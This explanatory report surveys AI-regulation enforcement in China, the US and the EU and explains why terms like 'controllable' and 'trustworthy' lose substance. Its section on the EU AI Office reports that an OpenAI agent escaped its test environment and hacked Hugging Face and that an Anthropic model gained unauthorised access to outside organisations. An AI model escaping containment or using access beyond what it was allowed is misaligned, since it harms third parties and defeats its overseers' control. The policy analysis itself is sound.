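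The court dismissed the claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It reasoned in four steps:

1. A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a promise on its provider's behalf, so the offer of 100,000 yuan bound nobody.
2. A chatbot is a service rather than a product in this context, which means that a user has to prove fault.
3. A provider has a strict duty to keep out content that the law prohibits. For ordinary mistakes, it has to warn users clearly and take the usual technical measures to improve reliability.
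4. The provider had displayed warnings and used a method that looks up sources before answering, so it was not at fault. Liang had also failed to show any loss.

The third step follows the division in China's Interim Measures for generative AI. The 2023 draft imposed a duty of result, so under it the provider could not have defended itself by citing its warnings. Liang might still have lost for lack of damage.

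Chinese judges have also used AI rules against a provider. In 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its image generator had copied the Japanese superhero Ultraman. It was a copyright case, but the court found that the company had not taken enough care, partly because it had failed to label generated images. Breaking a labelling rule can therefore count against a company in a lawsuit about something else.

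### American cases on accuracy claims

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than tossing a coin.

The FTC alleged that Workado had used only academic writing to train or adapt the model behind its AI content detector, although it advertised a much wider range of sources. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the legal problem was that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Under the order, Workado may advertise the effectiveness of its detectors only if it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and send the agency compliance reports for several years.

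These terms do not require Workado to improve the detector. It could drop the 98% figure and keep selling the same tool. "Accurate" has a very exact meaning in this order, because anyone can compare 98% with 53%, but the requirement applies only to the advertisement.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The lack of any basis for the claim was enough for the FTC's case, without proof of how often the service was wrong.

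The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, used a similar approach in September 2024 against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor verify them. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

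A claim like that takes a great deal of checking to support. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error in any of them. It would also have to define "severe". The disclosure duty handles the problem of weak evidence well, because a hospital that learns a company checked 5,000 summaries can see that the figure is a guess.

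The fourth American case shows the limit of this approach. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. The FTC sued in September 2024 because the feature could produce detailed reviews with no basis in the user's experience, and the order that followed banned Rytr from offering such a service. The agency set the order aside on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that the FTC now held that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. This was the FTC's first action under the part of President Trump's AI Action Plan that required it to review old orders.

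*FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes the FTC's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The objection is fair, since a user can write a false review with any word processor. But there is also a fair argument for the order, because a word processor doesn't invent the details, and a feature that turns a star rating into a story about a product has few honest uses.

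The change of administration affected the Rytr case but not the cases about advertising. Commissioners unanimously approved the DoNotPay order in the last days of the Biden administration and the Workado order under Trump. A company that exaggerates its model's accuracy in the United States therefore risks FTC action whichever party is in power, though the risk is much lower for a company whose model writes falsehoods at a user's request.

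### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the oldest AI-specific transparency rules for private employers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose between candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

To test compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly published an audit.

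The others did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which.

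In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls did not reach the right department.

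Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, and employers who don't comply leave out the notice that would tell them. The EU's right to an explanation has a similar weakness, since people have to know that a system played a part before they can ask about it.

### Chinese campaigns against misuse and missing labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) mostly enforces AI rules through campaigns, in which regional offices and platforms search for a particular kind of violation over several months. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted problems such as unlawful AI products, poorly managed training data and missing labels. The second focused on harmful uses such as rumours, impersonation and pornography.

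In June 2025, the CAC announced that in the first phase, authorities and platforms had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content and taken action against more than 3,700 accounts. In February 2026, it reported that a drive against unlabelled AI content had led to action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items.

These numbers are far larger than anything in Europe or the United States, but they are hard to interpret. The CAC did not report how much unlabelled content it missed or how many genuine posts platforms removed by mistake. The first campaign's totals also combine missing labels with offences such as software that creates fake nude pictures, so they don't measure how strictly the CAC enforces transparency.

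Judging by the CAC's figures for February, the people who post content bear the consequences. The CAC counted accounts, although the labelling rules put the first duty on the companies that generate the content. Acting against accounts may be the easier way to keep unlabelled videos off a platform, but it puts less pressure on a company whose generator leaves out the hidden label.

### The AI Office asks about control

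On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks.

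The requests mattered more because of two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered this insufficient.

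Commission officials have described the issue in terms of control. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their advanced models under control" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Chinese officials use a similar phrase, "always under human control".

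The questions are narrower, covering security, evaluation by outsiders and monitoring of how people use the models. Under security, the AI Office asks whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Testers can check that, but it is a property of the environment, and a secure environment would contain a model whether or not the model resists shutdown.

To fine a company whose model got out of control, the Commission would have to show, for example, that the company failed to assess an obvious risk of escape, took inadequate measures against it or did not report a serious incident. Article 55 does not forbid the loss of control itself. Losing control of the model would be strong evidence that the measures were inadequate, though the company could reply that it had followed the best methods available at the time.

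The companies may also have a defence on scope, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act for this reason. The argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company had yet used, and weaker for one already on sale in the EU. The exemption has no exception for a model that breaks into another company's computers during testing, although it is odd for a rule on systemic risk to stop applying at that point.

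In addition to sending letters, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models, by its own account. Since 10 August, it has also had detailed rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine. These cover how a provider must give access to its model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. With that access, officials could test a model instead of relying on a company's description of it. They may not be able to do this often, because the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

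On 6 December, the Commission was "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission reaches a decision, this will be the first case discussed here in which a regulator has had to specify how much control over a model is enough.

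### Rules without a case

The table includes no case under California's SB 53, the truth-seeking clauses in US government contracts or China's ethics review measures. That is weak evidence that everyone complies with them.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the state keeps incident reports confidential. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI disagreed, citing ambiguous wording in the framework. The group can't bring a case under the law, so its claim remained an allegation.

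When a vendor breaches a truth-seeking clause, it and the agency handle the breach between themselves and may settle it with a correction plan that nobody else sees. The standard clause for US federal agencies is only a few weeks old. Under China's ethics review measures, a company's own committee can reject or suspend a project without publishing anything.

Regulators and courts cannot enforce some duties because neither the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems nor New York's RAISE Act applies yet.

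The published record also over-represents cases that regulators wanted to publicise. The FTC announces its settlements, while the CAC publishes totals but few case files, and companies that change a product after talking privately with an authority usually don't advertise it. Headlines about fines are also a poor guide, because companies have overturned or are contesting about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that European authorities have announced since 2018, according to data reported by PPC Land.

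## Why the words change, and the case for and against codifying them

Most of the changes described so far happened while officials, legislators and companies were drafting the rules, before any regulator or court had applied them. Scholars and participants disagree about the cause. Some point to the companies that must comply, some to the EU's way of regulating risk, and some to the private bodies that write technical standards. Others doubt that the words meant much in the first place. Each explanation fits only some of the cases.

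### When a procedure comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how organisations shape the laws that govern them, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). Her subject was civil rights in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but told employers little about what they had to do. In Edelman's account, the rest happened in roughly four steps:

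1. Employers set up visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from one employer to the next, until people took them for what the law required.
3. Employees with a grievance used the internal procedure or gave up, so fewer disputes reached a court.
4. Judges began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked.

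Edelman and her colleagues tested the last step on about 1,000 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure.

California's SB 53 fits the first half of this account well. Several AI developers had published safety frameworks before any law required one, and the statute then required each large developer to follow its own framework. But legislators did this openly, whereas Edelman describes a slow drift in the courts. No court has yet applied SB 53. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice demanded more than the explanation the city of Vienna had accepted, instead of deferring.

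### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, blame the design of the AI Act. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), they argue that the EU treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, although trustworthiness and acceptable risk are different things.

Suppose a welfare office's fraud-detection tool wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to judge whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable, and it may decide that 2% is. A claimant who has waited eight months for the office to correct a mistake still has a good reason not to trust it. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, and concluded that the EU had oversimplified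 trust and overstated what the Act could do for it. People might end up trusting a system more or less than it deserves.

This theory explains how "controllable" changed in the EU's Code of Practice. A signatory sets its own limit for the risk of losing control of a model, and may release the model if the risk stays below that limit. The theory explains "transparent" less well, because a chatbot's provider generally has to tell people that they are talking to AI even if nobody would be harmed by not knowing.

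### Who decides how much is enough

The AI Act leaves many of its hardest questions to technical standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU has long used harmonised standards and the CE mark for product safety, but has never before used them to show compliance with fundamental rights.

An engineer can measure whether a toy has parts small enough to choke a child. But deciding whether an employer may check only a sample of rejected job applications, instead of all of them, requires weighing the employer's costs against the applicants' chances, and engineers have no special authority to do that.

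Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, tried to find out who was making these choices. In May 2025, it asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI standards, and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied in August that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

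By then, the group had complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so writing them should meet the same openness requirements as lawmaking. It wanted the committee's minutes and the experts' affiliations published, and consultants to name their clients. It also alleged that a few large companies dominate the work.

The Commission changed its account of its own role during the dispute. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted responsibility for "detailed monitoring". It had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the committee. But it maintained that the technical content was a matter for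 the standards bodies.

The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed the complaint in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She called the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue because standards may affect fundamental rights. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but it had not ruled on drafting documents.

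The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of a standard before approving it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and suggested how to do so.

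The draft standard on human oversight has a clause on systems too fast for people to intervene in. Unless the standards bodies become more open, outsiders can't easily check whether the people who wrote that clause work for companies that sell such systems.

Delegation explains who decides what a word means, but it does not predict whether the word will gain or lose substance. Legislators, not engineers, removed the wording on speed from Article 14, while the draft standard goes further on automation bias than the article does. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says the committee's standards focus on procedure and documentation. It proposes that the Commission write its own specifications where standards fail to address concerns about rights. It also suggests a benchmarking institute to handle questions that the committee avoids or answers badly.

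### Were the words empty before the law?

These three explanations assume that the words had substantive meaning before they became law. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the EU's expert group, gives reasons to doubt this.

Metzinger's task in the expert group was to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His *Ethics washing made in Europe* lists lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. The group's chairman asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable", and industry representatives then insisted that "red lines" be removed too. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that the final text contains neither expression and uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Of the group's 52 experts, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM.

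The change was already known three weeks before publication, when slides by Metzinger (2019), dated 19 March, noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

Metzinger called the result ethics washing, meaning that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019), who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment. Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. Still, in an extract from the same article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he describes the guidelines as a compromise he is not proud of, but the best in the world on the subject.

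His claim that nothing in the guidelines is non-negotiable goes slightly too far. greentfrapp (2019), in *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes a passage stating that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". However, a company can endorse dignity without giving up any product, whereas endorsing a list of forbidden uses would have required it to give some up.

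The same thing happens to words in AI research. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined many models' scores on general tests into a single measure of capability, then checked how closely the scores on each safety test followed it. Several did so closely, including those on a popular test of truthfulness. A developer can therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher score as progress on safety. Scores on other safety tests did not improve with capability, and more capable models tended to know more that could help someone build a weapon.

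This problem in the research could carry over into government contracts. If an agency accepts a general accuracy score as evidence that a model is "truthful", vendors will appear more truthful every year without doing anything about honesty.

The view that the words were empty from the start fits "human-centric", because nobody had agreed how to measure it, but it does not fit "controllable" in China. Although the Ethical Norms of 2021 had no penalties, they included a quite specific right to suspend an AI system, and the review measures of 2026 weakened that right.

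### What codification adds

Guidelines don't give anyone a right to go to court. In 2019, the expert group could only recommend that people receive explanations, but the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case won her claim to an explanation that same year because data protection law gave her a right to it.

The AI Act also restored one of Metzinger's red lines. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in unrelated settings. The ban covers companies as well as the state, and a breach carries the Act's highest fines. The Act did not restore his other two examples, since it excludes military uses and has no ban on AI that people cannot understand or control. Social scoring was a recognisable practice that legislators could define without solving a research problem.

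Even a weak duty produces records. OpenAI's published safety framework may be vague, but it gave the Midas Project something specific to accuse the company of breaking. The logs and test results that the EU requires may be more useful than the duties that produce them, because investigators can re-examine these records once researchers know what to look for.

Defenders of codification also see an advantage in vague words. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people accept a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. One legislator may support human oversight because it respects the dignity of job applicants, another because it catches product defects. If they had to agree on a reason first, the AI Act might not include Article 14, which requires human oversight.

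Courts can then make the words more exact, as the EU's judges did for Dun & Bradstreet's customer, but this can take years. The data protection regulation had applied since 2018, and until the ruling in 2025 companies largely decided for themselves what to tell people. Edelman's work suggests that everyone can come to regard such habits as compliance. The argument for vague words is therefore strongest where cases reach the courts early, which is a reason to worry about terms that no court has yet interpreted.

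### Procedure as the best available measure

A more modest defence is that lawmakers ask for plans and reports because nobody can yet measure the property itself. This is convincing for corrigibility, which researchers can test only indirectly.

China's standard still has no pass mark for accuracy. The limits of science are a poor explanation for this, because anyone can ask a chatbot 1,000 factual questions and count the correct answers. California also didn't need better science to keep the shutdown duty in SB 1047. In both cases, cost, industry objections or political priorities are more likely explanations.

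Future evidence could count against each explanation:

| Explanation or defence | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies' procedures come to define compliance | Authorities regularly penalise companies whose paperwork is complete but whose overseers miss errors |
| The EU reduced trustworthiness to acceptable risk | The final standards set a minimum level of oversight or accuracy that applies however small the risk |
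| Standards bodies make the value choices | The Commission often rejects or restricts standards because it disagrees with those choices |
| The words were empty before the law | Company records show that firms dropped or redesigned products because of the 2019 guidelines |
| Vague words let courts adapt the law | Few disputes reach a court, or judges accept whatever practice companies have settled on |
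| Lawmakers rely on procedure because they cannot measure the property | They still ask only for procedures after a reliable and affordable test exists |

Some of this evidence exists already. The missing accuracy mark in China counts against the last explanation, at least for that word.

### When the word changes but the law does not

In all these cases the word stayed the same while the duty attached to it changed. In September 2026, the US government did the reverse. On the day technology leaders signed the White House Accord, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

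The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A spam filter fits that description, so in official American usage it is now Super Intelligence. AI developers usually reserve the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

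The explanations above aren't needed to account for Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence". Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

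A word can change quickly when no legal duty depends on it. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log of government web pages, recorded 45 uses of "AI" on the AI.gov site on 2 October and none by 29 October. The change is still incomplete elsewhere. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported on 6 December that a State Department page described a project as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then called the technology "AI" four times further down. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term, so a company that sells the same chatbot to the federal and California governments may soon have to use a different term for each.

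The practical danger is that readers will confuse the order's meaning of "superintelligence" with the usual one in other laws. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover every spam filter, so readers have to check the definition to know what a proposal would prohibit.

The renaming could still lead to a change in the law. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who expects Congress to reserve the term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". If Congress put that narrower meaning into the existing AI statutes, those statutes would apply to far fewer systems.
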